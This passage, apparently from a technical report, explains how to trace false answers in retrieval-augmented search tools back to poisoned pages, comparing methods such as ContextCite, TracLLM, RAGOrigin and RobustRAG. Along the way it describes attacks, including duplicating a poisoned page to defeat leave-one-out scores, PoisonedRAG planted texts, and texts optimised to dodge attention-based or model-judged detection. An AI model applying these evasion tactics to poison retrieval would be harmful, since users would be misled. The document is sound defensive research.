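Removing E alone leaves 0.76, so E scores 0.04. Removing F alone leaves 0.77, so F scores 0.03. Removing both lowers the probability of the false sentence by 0.75, but each page scores low because the other keeps the sentence likely. A poisoner can therefore defeat the leave-one-out score by publishing a page twice.

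Honest pages can mask one another's influence in the same way. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for the same query often overlap in content. If the answer had said "six months", pages A, B and C might each have scored close to zero, even though the model had relied on all three.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a group of players, deals with this by also testing each page when others are absent. Let *n* be the number of pages, *R* any set of pages that does not include page *i*, and *v*(*R*) the probability of the sentence when the context contains only the pages in *R*. Then

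φ(*i*) = Σ over all *R* of [ |*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*R* with *i* added) − *v*(*R*) ]

This is the average change when page *i* joins the context, taken over every order in which the pages could arrive. If we keep the honest pages in the context throughout, there are only two orders to consider:

- E arrives first and raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.77, a change of 0.72. F then adds 0.03.
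- F arrives first and raises it from 0.05 to 0.76, a change of 0.71. E then adds 0.04.

The Shapley value is (0.72 + 0.04)/2 = 0.38 for E and (0.71 + 0.03)/2 = 0.37 for F. Both pages now stand out, and their scores add up to 0.75, the effect of the pair.

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) lists the four conditions that only this rule satisfies together. The scores add up to the total effect, pages with identical effects get equal scores, a page that never changes anything gets zero, and a page's score for two effects combined is the sum of its scores for each. Because identical pages get equal scores, copies share the credit. If five copies together raised the probability by 0.75 and any one of them would have been enough, each would score 0.15. Many copies could make each score small, so an operator should also try removing similar pages together.

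The drawback is the amount of computation required. Two pages have four combinations, but 26 pages, the average number ChatGPT consulted per question in the home-internet study, have about 67 million. In practice, researchers sample some of the orders or combinations and estimate the scores from those.

### ContextCite

ContextCite estimates the influence of many pieces of text from a small number of random removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues usually divide the context into sentences, but the same procedure works for whole pages:

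1. Keep or drop each piece at random, with equal chances, and repeat this to make 32 reduced contexts.
2. Calculate the probability of the original sentence in each one.
3. Convert each probability *p* to its logit, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, while logits have no limits, which makes them easier to fit with a straight-line formula.
4. Fit the formula logit(*p*) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *vᵢ* is 1 if piece *i* is present and 0 if it is absent.
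5. Use each weight *wᵢ* as the score of piece *i*.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many to exactly zero. A sentence in an answer usually depends on only a few pieces of the context, which is why LASSO suits the problem and why so few removals are enough. In one example, the researchers fitted 98 sentences using 32 removals. The removals take about 32 times as much computation as the original answer, but the same set can be used to score every sentence in it.

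In the filter example without page F, the logit is 1.39 with page E and −2.94 without it, so E's weight would be about 4.3 before the penalty. With both E and F in the context, a straight-line fit to the four combinations gives them weights of about 2.2 and 2.1. Both would still rank at the top, but the formula fits less well because it assumes that the second copy adds as much as the first. It predicts a probability of 0.91 with both pages and 0.12 with neither, compared with true values of 0.80 and 0.05.

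Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when many sources contain the same information. With five copies of the poisoned text, a random removal drops all of them only once in 32 tries on average. There is about a 36% chance that every one of the 32 reduced contexts still contains at least one copy, which leaves no record of how the model answers without the poison. The researchers suggest setting aside a few removals to check how well the formula predicts their results. Poor predictions would warn an operator that the scores are unreliable.

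They also tested whether the method could find prompt injections, and report that it ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. That figure depends heavily on the tests with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, where the method ranked the injection first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. With the even smaller Phi-3-mini, it ranked first 90% of 20 handwritten injections and 85% of 22 character strings optimised by software. Both models date from 2024, and none of the attacks was a plausible false claim like the one on page E.

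One ContextCite failure is relevant to page E because the injection changed only a detail. The question was what the pool player Yukio Akakariyama was famous for, and the injection told the model to mention 10-ball, a type of pool. The model took most of its answer from the genuine article but added a false reference to 10-ball, and ContextCite did not rank the injection first. An operator auditing the filter answer should therefore score the sentence about the interval separately from the recall.

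Scoring sentences separately can miss a page's indirect influence. Suppose the answer continued, "So two cartridges will last four years." The calculation for this sentence keeps the earlier "24 months", so the model could still work out the four years without page E. Page E would score close to zero for a sentence that follows entirely from its false claim. The operator has to score the earlier sentence to find the source.

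### TracLLM

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, reduce the cost for long contexts by testing groups of texts before individual ones. In their main tests, the method returns the five texts with the most influence on an answer that someone already knows to be wrong. If the context has 50 texts, the search goes like this:

1. Divide the 50 texts into eight groups of six or seven.
2. Score each group by its effect on the probability of the answer, and keep the best five.
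3. Split those groups in half and score the ten smaller groups.
4. Keep the best five again, and continue until each remaining group is a single text.

TracLLM scores each group in three ways and takes the highest score. The first removes the group, the second gives the model only that group, and the third computes a modified Shapley value. The modified version uses 20 random orders and averages only the largest 20% of the changes, or four.

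The researchers explain this with two facts, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Neither fact alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie, so each matters only when it arrives second. An ordinary average mixes that large change with the small one from arriving first. A copy, by contrast, matters only when it arrives first, but the remedy works for copies too. Over 20 orders, the four largest changes for page E would almost certainly all be 0.72, so E would score 0.72 instead of 0.38, and F would score 0.71.

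The main test with false claims used a known attack, PoisonedRAG, on 100 questions from each of three sets. For each question, the attack planted five texts in a large database, all supporting the same wrong answer, and the system retrieved 50 texts. On NQ, a set of real Google queries, TracLLM found 89% of the planted texts, while leave-one-out found 24%. Leave-one-out missed so many because each planted text could generally produce the wrong answer by itself, so removing one had little effect while others remained. Averaging only the largest changes raised the share found by the Shapley version of TracLLM from 78% to 90% on NQ.

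A test with one planted text is closer to the original filter example. Averaged over the three sets of questions, TracLLM included the planted text in its list of five 92% of the time, compared with 78% for giving the model each text by itself. But when only one text is poisoned, at least four of the five texts on the list are always harmless.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their method always finds the responsible texts. The proof covers cases where the answer appears only if all the responsible texts are present and cases where any one of them is enough. It also requires the list to be long enough to hold them all. Real models don't fit these cases as neatly, since pages A, B and C may weaken page E's effect without cancelling it. Still, the proof explains why a poisoner can't easily avoid detection by writing a more persuasive page, because the more a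 page changes the answer, the more the answer changes when the operator removes it.

### AttnTrace

A faster approach uses the model's attention weights as it processes the answer. These weights set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) scores each text by the attention weights from the answer to that text. It averages only the five tokens in each text with the highest weights, because most of the others add noise.

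Copies are a problem here too, because the model divides its attention among them. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each with 40% of the texts, and averages the results. Some selections contain only one or two of the copies, which then receive more attention.

The researchers compared their method with the others on the PoisonedRAG attack, using Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Planted texts found, NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Time per answer, NQ |
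|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24% | 27% | 34% | 33 seconds |
| Each text by itself | 87% | 77% | 75% | 2 seconds |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 83% | 74% | 75% | 180 seconds |
| Shapley values, 10 orders | 82% | 75% | 72% | 152 seconds |
| TracLLM | 89% | 80% | 79% | 144 seconds |
| AttnTrace | 96% | 95% | 89% | 9 seconds |

Giving the model each text by itself was the fastest method and nearly as good as TracLLM, because each planted text could produce the wrong answer on its own. The TracLLM paper also tested an attack built from two texts that worked only together. In that test, testing each text alone found 36% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 91%. AttnTrace found 99% in the same kind of test.

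AttnTrace also withstood an attempt to evade it. The researchers optimised planted texts to produce the wrong answer while attracting little attention, but the method still identified every text that produced the wrong answer, apparently because the texts could not do both.

However, attention is only indirect evidence of influence, because a model can attend to a page without the answer depending on it. In the ContextCite tests, a simpler attention score did almost as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but quite poorly with Phi-3-mini. An operator could use attention to find the likely pages quickly, then remove them to see whether the sentence depends on them. In a check of this kind on NQ, with three planted texts per question, removing AttnTrace's top five texts reduced Llama-3.1-8B's rate of wrong answers from 48% to 5%, the same as with no planted texts.

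The planted texts in these tests were probably easier to detect than page E would be. PoisonedRAG texts typically begin by repeating the user's question so that the search retrieves them, and they exist only to support one answer. Page E looks like an ordinary guide and may contain 1,000 words of accurate advice around a single false number.

### Influence is not malice

Page D has an influence of 0.75 on the true sentence about the recall, the same as page E has on the false sentence about the interval, so no threshold can separate the two pages. Automatically removing every page with a score above 0.5 would correct the interval but also delete the safety warning.

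A search tool is supposed to let pages change its answers, especially when they contain information the model lacks. A page will therefore have a high influence score if it is the only one reporting important news that the model could not have learned in training.

In one ContextCite test, the researchers inserted a string of characters into a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite attributed the refusal to a genuine sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused without the planted string, so ContextCite had identified the real cause. An auditor who assumed the most influential sentence was the attack would have accused the wrong author.

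Wang and colleagues also recommend using TracLLM to trace bad answers that no attacker caused, such as Google's suggestion to put glue on pizza, which came from a joke.

A low score does not show that a page is harmless either. Pages E and F each score only 0.03 or 0.04 under leave-one-out when both are in the context. A page written to deceive scores zero if the model ignores it, but it may succeed with a different question or model.

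Despite this objection, the score helps a reviewer choose which page to inspect. Someone investigating "24 months" might otherwise have to read every retrieved page, including many that the answer never cites. The score narrows this to page E for the interval and page D for the recall, though the reviewer still needs outside evidence to tell the two pages apart.

Wang and colleagues tested this two-step approach on prompt injections. A detector called DataSentinel wrongly flagged every clean long context. When they used AttnTrace to pick the three most influential texts and gave the detector only those, it wrongly flagged 6% of clean cases and missed between 0% and 21% of attacks, depending on the type. The detector would not help with page E, which contains no injection, so a person or a fact-checking system would have to check the selected texts instead.

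Negative scores are another clue in the filter example. Pages A, B and C make "24 months" slightly less likely, and no page makes the recall less likely. A reviewer who opened the pages with negative scores would find the six-month figure missing from the answer. But this works only if the tool retrieved pages that contradict page E. If page E had contained a made-up recall instead, there might have been no page to contradict it.

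### Who can run these tests

To measure influence directly, an auditor needs the exact text the model read, the same model, and a way to obtain token probabilities. The operator has all three. It can run the tests after a complaint or on a sample of answers, without scoring every answer it gives.

Someone who can rerun the model but can't see its probabilities can count answers instead. In the filter example, 20 runs for each version of the context would give "24 months" about 16 times with page E and once without it, which is a clear difference. Small effects need far more runs. When page F is also present, removing page E lowers the rate only from 80% to 76%, and reducing the standard error of that difference to two percentage points would take about 850 runs of each version.

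For models that do not reveal probabilities, a version of TracLLM compares each new answer with the original using BLEU, a score for shared words and phrases. With GPT-4o-mini, this version found 90% of injected instructions. But "every 24 months" and "every six months" share most of their words, so in the filter case, counting the answers that give 24 months would be a better measure.

Having another model grade each new answer can introduce errors. Patel and colleagues had a model grade two answers that meant the same thing to human readers, and over ten runs one answer averaged 0.3 and the other 1.0. If removing a page had only changed the wording from one answer to the other, the page would have appeared to have an influence of 0.7, almost as large as page E's.

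### Testing with a different model

An outside reviewer rarely has the original context or model, but can save copies of the pages the tool consulted, if the company lists them, and test those with an open model. The reviewer should measure the probability the open model assigns to the original sentence rather than generate a new answer, because the aim is to explain the answer the user received.

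There is some evidence that a smaller model's leave-one-out scores can stand in for a larger model's. Liu and colleagues took answers written by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and compared its scores for them with those of smaller Llama models. The correlation was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion. However, the models came from the same developer and had similar training, and the questions were ordinary, with no planted pages. A reviewer studying ChatGPT or Gemini can't use a smaller model that is known to be so similar.

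In AttnTrace, Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to identify the texts behind answers from other developers' commercial models, including GPT-5. On NQ, with three planted texts per question, it found 97% of the texts behind GPT-5's wrong answers. Removing the top five texts cut GPT-5's rate of wrong answers from 42% to 4%, the same as with no planted texts, which shows that the smaller model had found texts that influenced GPT-5.

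But in that test, the planted texts argued for the wrong answer so directly that almost any model would detect them. A plausible page can mislead some models and not others. In the test of 13 models, a single forged page sometimes misled Gemini 3 Flash but never Claude Sonnet 4.6. A reviewer who used Claude to investigate an answer from Gemini might find that the forged page made no difference, and wrongly clear the page.

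The opposite mistake could harm an honest publisher. Suppose the original model had wrongly learned in training that filters last 24 months, and its answer did not depend on a page that misprinted the same figure. A smaller model that had learned nothing about filters would rely on that page, so removing it would sharply lower the probability of "24 months". The reviewer would then blame the page for an error the original model would have made without it.

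The saved pages may also differ from what the original tool read. It may have read only a snippet or a summary, and page E may have changed since then. With a Google answer, the reviewer might have only pages D and E, so the test would omit the three pages that contradict page E. The surrounding software can also affect the result, as the tests of Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw showed.

MaxShapley avoids rerunning the search model. Patel and colleagues designed it to pay publishers for their contributions to search answers. A separate model divides the answer into key points and rates how well each page supports each point. MaxShapley can quickly calculate exact Shapley values from these ratings because each point's score depends only on the best page available for it. If the two points in the filter answer have equal weight, pages D and E each receive half the credit, so a publisher would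 earn as much for the false interval as for the genuine recall.

These scores measure how much each page supports the answer, not whether the model used that page. If the model had remembered "24 months" and ignored page E, page E would still receive half the credit. MaxShapley can help a reviewer find the pages that contain a claim, including ones the answer does not cite, but it cannot show that any of them caused the answer.

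A reviewer with API access to the original model can use a different model to find the pages that probably influenced the answer, then test those pages on the original. They would give the original model the saved pages with and without page E and count how often it answers "24 months". If the API can block a website, they can also repeat the live search with page E's site blocked. This would take many runs, because a fresh search may bring in new pages.

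## Tracing a known wrong answer back to its source

Traceback means starting from an answer known to be wrong and finding the page or passage responsible. In the filter example, it might begin when a customer who has the manual tells the operator that the cartridge lasts six months, not 24. The operator then knows the question and the wrong answer, and can look for text that would lead a model to answer that question that way.

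Without a complaint, an auditor has to determine whether any page is poisoned at all. A correct complaint makes the search much easier. In the earlier calculation, with one page in 1,000 poisoned, only 7% of the screen's flags were right. If a complaint is correct and one poisoned page is among the 26 that ChatGPT consults on average, about 75% of the same screen's flags would be right.

Researchers usually assume that the complaint comes from a user who honestly reports the error through a feedback button. A reader who believes page E has no reason to complain, so an operator can trace only the errors someone caught with other evidence.

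*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, separates methods that trace an answer to parts of its context, such as ContextCite and TracLLM, from methods that identify the responsible documents. Two of the document methods, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, search the whole collection a system retrieves from, so they can also find a poisoned text that the answer being traced did not use but a later answer might.

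| Method | Starts from | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | Question, wrong answer and document collection | Suspect texts |
| RAGOrigin | Question, wrong answer and document collection | Suspect texts |
| RAGCharacter | Question, wrong answer and log of the run | Suspect words within a text |
| TRACE | Question and retrieved texts, before any answer | An alarm and the suspected false answer |

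### RAGForensics

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics, which works in rounds:

1. Retrieve the five texts most relevant to the question.
2. Show a language model the question, the wrong answer and one of the texts, and ask whether the text tries to induce that answer. Repeat this for each text.
3. Set aside the texts that get a yes, and retrieve again from the rest of the collection.
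4. Stop when the model has cleared five texts.

The prompt tells the judging model to ignore whether the text is true, so the method depends entirely on the complaint being right.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on three collections with millions of texts each. They planted five texts per question, used three kinds of attack, and gathered 50 wrong answers for each attack in each collection. RAGForensics wrongly flagged 0.4–2.7% of honest texts and missed 0–3.2% of planted ones. It performed about as well with up to 40 planted texts per question.

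For comparison, the researchers had the answering model explain which texts it had used. Its explanations rarely implicated an honest text, but they missed 17–33% of the planted texts that made false claims.

Removing the texts that RAGForensics flagged usually stopped the wrong answer but did not always produce the right one. On the NQ questions, the original wrong answers all disappeared, but only 52–56% of the new answers were correct. An operator who removes page E should therefore ask the filter question again before closing the complaint.

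The same check helps identify errors that no attacker caused. If the model still gives the wrong answer after the researchers remove every flagged text, they conclude that it learned the answer in training. The error could also remain because the method missed a planted text.

### RAGOrigin

Members of the same group later found a serious weakness in RAGForensics. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested it against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. In two collections, it missed 54–87% of the planted texts, apparently because instructions in those texts misled the judging model.

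Their own method, RAGOrigin, uses scores instead of a model's verdict on each text:

1. Rank the collection by similarity to the question and divide it into groups of five. Starting from the top, have the model answer the question from one group at a time. Stop when half of the groups tried have not produced the wrong answer.
2. Give each text in those groups three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a model can predict the question from the text, and how well the model can predict the wrong answer from the question and the text.
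3. Put the three scores on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The average of the three results is the text's responsibility score.
4. Use k-means clustering to split the texts into two groups with similar scores, and flag the group with the higher scores.

The search goes beyond the five texts the model read, because a planted text in sixth place would move into the top five once the operator removed those above it.

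The main tests covered nine attacks and five collections, again with five planted texts per question. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of honest texts and missed at most 1% of planted ones. On NQ, ContextCite had error rates of 24–36% for both. RAGOrigin also still worked when the complaint paraphrased the wrong answer and when the researchers added ten relevant texts to the collection after the error.

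The filter example shows how the method could fail on the web. Suppose the tool answers "24 months" from pages A to E, but not from the next five pages, which are less relevant. The search then stops with ten pages. Pages A, B, C and E match the question equally well, because all four are about how often to change the cartridge. Page D and the other five match it equally poorly, and only page E makes "24 months" likely. With just two levels for each score, the results are:

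| Pages | Similarity to question | Predicting the question | Predicting "24 months" | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.22 | 1.22 | 3.00 | 1.82 |
| A, B and C | 1.22 | 1.22 | −0.33 | 0.71 |
| D and five others | −0.82 | −0.82 | −0.33 | −0.66 |

Page E has the highest score, but the largest gap separates pages A, B and C from the pages below them. The clustering would therefore flag A, B, C and E, three of which are honest and correct.

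This is less likely in the published tests because many planted texts repeat the question and so match it better than honest texts do. On the web, though, honest publishers also write pages to match common questions. In one test on NQ, the researchers deleted every text with the correct answer, and the share of honest texts wrongly flagged fell from as much as 3% to zero, which suggests that texts with the correct answer are among those most likely to be wrongly flagged.

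The clustering also produces a higher-scoring group when nothing is poisoned. To guard against this, the researchers propose asking the model the question without any texts and attributing the error to its training if it gives the same wrong answer. In tests without planted texts, this check correctly identified 97% of errors as not caused by poisoning. It would not rule out poisoning if an honest page misprinted the interval as 24 months, because the model would not make that error without the page.

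### RAGCharacter

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin flag whole texts, which is imprecise when the poisoned part is short. In the forum experiments, the sentence about Sol Azteca was the only false part of a genuine Reddit discussion. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, which is designed to find the words responsible for a wrong answer.

It needs a log of the original run, including the exact text that the model read. It then hides parts of that text and runs the model again:

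1. Find the highest-ranked text that contains the wrong answer, hide those words and rerun the model. Stop if the wrong answer disappears.
2. Otherwise, hide up to five texts, one at a time, and choose the one whose removal weakens the wrong answer most.
3. Repeat this with up to five sentences in that text, and then with up to 12 phrases if necessary.
4. Shorten the best passage by repeated halving while hiding it still suppresses the wrong answer.
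5. If the wrong answer remains, keep those words hidden and start again, for at most three rounds.

Cui and Liu illustrate this with a system that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. One retrieved text correctly names Canberra, another calls Sydney the largest city but not the capital, and a planted note states that the capital is Sydney. Two texts contain the word "Sydney", but only hiding the planted note removes the error. The method then narrows the source down to the false sentence in the note, and finally to a few words.

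The researchers compared the characters it marked with those in the planted claim, using F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Averaged over six models, the scores for five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on NQ and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, a collection based on Bing queries. Up to 13% of the marked characters on NQ and 23% on MS MARCO were not part of the planted claim, compared with 76–98% for RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, which mark whole texts.

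Even when Cui and Liu adapted those two methods to return a phrase, the methods scored only 0.28–0.82 with four open models, compared with 0.77–0.98 for RAGCharacter. The adapted methods often returned a phrase that supported the wrong answer but had not caused it.

These scores cover only answers that repeated a planted claim. GPT-5-mini usually declined to answer and repeated a planted claim in 3–10% of cases. The method also relies partly on finding the wrong answer's words in the retrieved text. If the tool had written "every two years", a search for those words would not find the "24 months" on page E.

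RAGCharacter can also trace the wrong answer to an honest page by chance. Suppose page A ranks above page E and mentions a 24-month warranty. The method would hide that mention first and rerun the model once. The tool answers "24 months" in only 80% of runs even when page E is present, so the new answer has a 20% chance of being "six months" anyway. The method would then stop and identify page A as the source. To prevent this, an operator could repeat each test several times or make the model give the same output for the same context.

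### TRACE

TRACE, the method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, looks for influential words that several of the retrieved texts share. It does this before the model answers, so it does not need a complaint about a wrong answer.

For each text, it measures how strongly each token affects the probability that the model will write "Yes, the answer is:". If *xᵢ* is the list of numbers that represents token *i* inside the model, and *y* is that phrase, then

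influence of token *i* = ‖ ∂ log *p*(*y* | *x₁*, …, *xₙ*) / ∂*xᵢ* ‖

A large value means a small change to the token's representation would change the probability a lot. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each text, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps those that appear in enough of the texts. It then tests each phrase by measuring which tokens make the model likely to write that phrase. If the phrase's own words are among the most influential in enough texts, TRACE raises an alarm and reports those words as the suspected false answer.

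In the main tests, all five retrieved texts were poisoned and supported the same false answer. TRACE detected 88.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13.2% of clean questions, with thresholds of four texts in the initial search and three in the second test.

With one poisoned text among the five, the same thresholds produced an alarm in only 10.0% of cases, a lower rate than for clean questions, so an alarm at this setting is not evidence of a single poisoned page. Lowering both thresholds to two texts raised the rate to 68.4%, but TRACE named the planted answer in only 7.6% of cases. In about eight of every nine alarms, it named other words. The researchers say they have not validated TRACE for isolated poisoned documents.

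In the filter example, only page E gives the interval as "24", while A, B and C give it as "six". With a threshold of three texts or fewer, TRACE could flag "six" as the planted answer. It made this kind of mistake in a test on 17 questions for which at least three honest texts supported the correct answer. The false alarm rate was 39.2%, and TRACE flagged the correct answer as suspicious in 31.4% of all test runs.

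Longer lists of pages make false alarms more common because unpoisoned texts have more chances to share words. With unchanged thresholds, the false alarm rate rose to 58.3% for 10 texts and 84.8% for 20. An operator would have to recalibrate TRACE before using it on 26 pages.

### From a closed collection to the open web

TRACE fails with a single page because it relies on repetition. RAGForensics checks each text separately, so it should be able to flag page E without a second copy. A single page may even be easier for RAGCharacter to identify, since no other copy can produce the wrong answer when it hides page E. If there were five copies and any one was enough to produce "24 months", hiding one in each of three rounds would leave two in the context.

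This reasoning is no substitute for a test on the web. The published error rates for RAGForensics come from tests with 5 to 40 planted texts per question, and RAGOrigin's main tests used five. If RAGForensics checked 26 web pages with only one poisoned, and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the honest ones, it would flag an average of 0.7 honest publishers' pages per complaint. If it also flagged page E, the poisoned one, about 40% of its flags would be wrong.

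The tests also used a fixed collection that the operator controlled, and mostly short answers to a single question. A search tool rewrites the question into several queries, so page D may match one of those queries well but the user's question poorly. An operator can block page E from its tool, but it can't take the page off the web or stop its author from publishing the same claim at another address. RAGCharacter avoids some of these problems by using the log, but its result applies only to that run, because a new search may find another page with the same claim.

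Attackers may also write pages to evade traceback. The RAGForensics researchers tried texts that misdescribed their own purpose or included the correct answer, and the method still missed at most 4.7%. RAGOrigin missed none of the planted texts on NQ when its developers diluted them with other material or optimised them to lower its scores, and it wrongly flagged at most 4% of honest texts. Each method's developers designed these attacks themselves. RAGForensics passed its developers' first tests but then failed badly against the refusal attacks, so these results are weak evidence of how either method would handle other attacks. Cui and Liu leave attacks adapted to RAGCharacter for future work.

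### What a traceback proves

The strongest evidence comes from rerunning the model with the suspect text hidden. If hiding only "24 months" on page E repeatedly changes the answer to "six months", the operator has shown that this text produced the wrong answer. This proof requires an accurate log, and signed records of the stored passages can help show that the log is accurate. A flag from RAGForensics or RAGOrigin is only a lead until the operator runs such a test, because a text can support the wrong answer without having caused it.

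Even after a successful rerun, other pages may have contributed to the error. If two pages produce a wrong answer only in combination, hiding either one removes the error. A rerun also doesn't show what the author intended, since a page with an honest misprint would give the same result as page E.

Traceback does not show that the text is false either, since that judgement comes from the complaint. Suppose the filter's manufacturer wanted to hide the recall and reported "Batch 7 was recalled" as an error. RAGForensics would correctly find that page D leads to that sentence. RAGCharacter would hide the recall notice, detect that the sentence had disappeared, and also identify page D. Both traces would be correct, but an operator that removed page D because of them would delete a true safety warning.

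Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGOrigin is vulnerable to such false reports and recommend that a person verify them. Here, that person would have to confirm the recall with a source other than the manufacturer's complaint, such as a public recall register.

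## Whether agreement among pages exposes the false one

Pages A, B and C in the filter example give six months, and page E gives 24. Someone who can see all five pages could suspect page E without a complaint, a manual or access to the model, by reasoning like this:

1. The tool retrieved several honest pages about the interval.
2. Honest pages are usually right, so they usually agree with one another.
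3. A poisoned page contradicts them, because its author wants a different answer.
4. The page that disagrees with the others is therefore the most suspect.

Each of the three premises can fail. There may be no honest pages on the subject, as when Liu and colleagues published posts about a concept they had invented. Honest pages can also agree on something that is no longer true. Suppose the manufacturer shortened the interval last week from 24 months to six, and only one of four pages gives the new figure. The rule would then reject the only correct page.

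A poisoned page also doesn't have to contradict other sources. The sentence recommending Sol Azteca, the invented restaurant, added a name to the Reddit thread without conflicting with anything else in it.

The rule also depends on what counts as disagreeing. If standing alone is enough, the recall goes along with the 24 months.

### Contradicted or not mentioned

A better rule treats a claim that other pages contradict differently from one that they do not mention.

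| Claim | A, B and C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the cartridge every 24 months | Contradict it | Does not mention it | Supports it |
| The manufacturer recalled batch 7 | Do not mention it | Supports it | Does not mention it |

If only contradictions count against a claim, the auditor suspects page E and keeps page D. But the auditor also keeps a false claim on a subject no other page covers, such as a made-up recall.

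A page's omission of a claim can be evidence against it when the page would be expected to mention the claim if it were true. Suppose maintenance guides each mention 5% of genuine recalls and never mention a false one. If three independent guides omit a recall, the odds that it is real are multiplied by 0.95³, or 0.86, which hardly changes them. If three independent recall registers omit it, and each lists 95% of genuine recalls and no false ones, the factor is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The auditor therefore has to consider what kind of pages omit the claim, as well as how many.

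### RobustRAG

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built the comparison of pages into the way a system writes its answer. Their method, RobustRAG, works like this in its keyword version:

1. Give the model the question and one page at a time, and ask it to answer from that page or reply "I don't know".
2. Set aside the "I don't know" replies.
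3. Extract the keywords from each remaining answer, counting a keyword once per answer however often it appears there.
4. Keep the keywords that enough of the answers share.
5. Give the model the question and the surviving keywords, without the pages, and have it write the final answer.

A page can add only one to the count of any keyword, however persuasive it is. An instruction hidden on one page also can't affect how the model reads the others.

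The result depends on the threshold in step 4. For short answers, the researchers required a keyword to appear in 20% of the remaining answers or in three, whichever was fewer. In the filter example, four pages give an interval, so the threshold is 0.8 and a keyword from a single page passes. The model would then receive both "24 months" and "six months", in alphabetical order and without their counts. The 40% threshold that the researchers used for long answers would remove "24 months", but also a recall that only page D reports.

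Another version combines probabilities instead of keywords. At each step, the model computes probabilities for the next token from each page separately, and the system adds them up for each token. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one page can add at most 1 to any token's total. In long answers, if the two leading tokens have similar totals, the system uses the token the model would choose without any pages.

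Xiang and colleagues tested both versions of RobustRAG with two small models and one malicious page among ten. On short-answer questions, when the malicious page made a false claim, the models gave the attacker's answer 37–80% of the time without a defence and 3–15% with RobustRAG.

### What the certificate guarantees

A test with known attacks does not show what a cleverer attacker could do. RobustRAG therefore comes with a certificate, a proof that the quality of an answer cannot fall below a certain level whatever the attacker writes. Let *a* be the correct answer, *r* the system's answer and *M*(*r*, *a*) a score for its quality. The system has a certificate of *τ* for a question and a given number of malicious pages if

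*M*(*r*, *a*) ≥ *τ* for every answer *r* that the system could give with that many malicious pages

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote of the pages. If the honest pages' leading answer is ahead by more votes than there are poisoned pages, the poisoned pages cannot overturn it. In the filter example, six months has three honest votes and no other interval has any, so one or two poisoned pages could not win the vote, but three could tie it.

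The researchers calculated certificates for 100 questions from each question set and for 50 biographies, using real Google results. The ranges cover two models and the different versions of RobustRAG, with one malicious page in ten.

| Task | Score without an attack | Certified score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, recent news | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answers, recent news | 61–71% | 31–38% |
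| Short answers, Natural Questions (NQ) | 53–62% | 26–36% |
| Biographies, out of 100 | 62–71 | 39–51 |

A certified accuracy of 71% means the system would answer 71% of these questions correctly no matter what the attacker wrote on the one malicious page.

The multiple-choice results also show how often honest pages agree on the truth. For about 70% of the questions, the honest pages favoured the correct answer by more than one vote. For about 20%, the vote was wrong even without an attack, because the pages lacked the answer, the pages were mistaken, or the model misread them.

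Short answers are free text, so the proof has to cover every combination of keywords that an attacker could push over the threshold, and a question scores zero if the proof fails. The lower figures for short answers therefore do not show that the pages agreed less. Certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum, and the real attacks did much less damage than that minimum allows for. The guarantee disappeared when half the pages were malicious.

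Calculating a certificate requires the honest pages and the correct answer, so an auditor cannot calculate one for a live search answer but can use the vote count in a similar way. In the filter example, six months leads by three votes to one. If at most one page is poisoned, six months must be the most common answer among the honest pages, because removing any one vote leaves it ahead, though the honest pages could still be wrong.

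### Using the separate answers as an audit

RobustRAG is designed to protect the final answer, but its first step also produces a record that an auditor can use. For the question about the interval, the record would be: A, six months; B, six months; C, six months; D, no answer; E, 24 months. The auditor can see at once that the pages conflict and that only E gives a different answer, whether or not the tool cited any of them.

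When the model reads each page alone, every copy still gives the figure of 24 months, so the copies do not hide one another as they do when an operator removes one page at a time.

The record shows what each page states but not which page the model relied on, so an operator would still have to test whether page E influenced the answer. An outside reviewer who has the list of retrieved pages can produce a similar record with any model that reads accurately, not just the one that wrote the answer.

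The auditor has to check every claim in the answer against every page. Checking only the claim about the interval would make page D look useless. Checking the claim that the manufacturer recalled batch 7 would show that page D reports a recall and that no page contradicts it.

### Choosing the largest group of pages without contradictions

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) filters pages by checking for contradictions instead of shared keywords. One model answers the question from each page separately. A second model, trained to detect contradictions between statements, then compares every pair of answers. The system picks the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives those pages to the first model in full. If two groups are the same size, it picks the one with higher-ranked pages.

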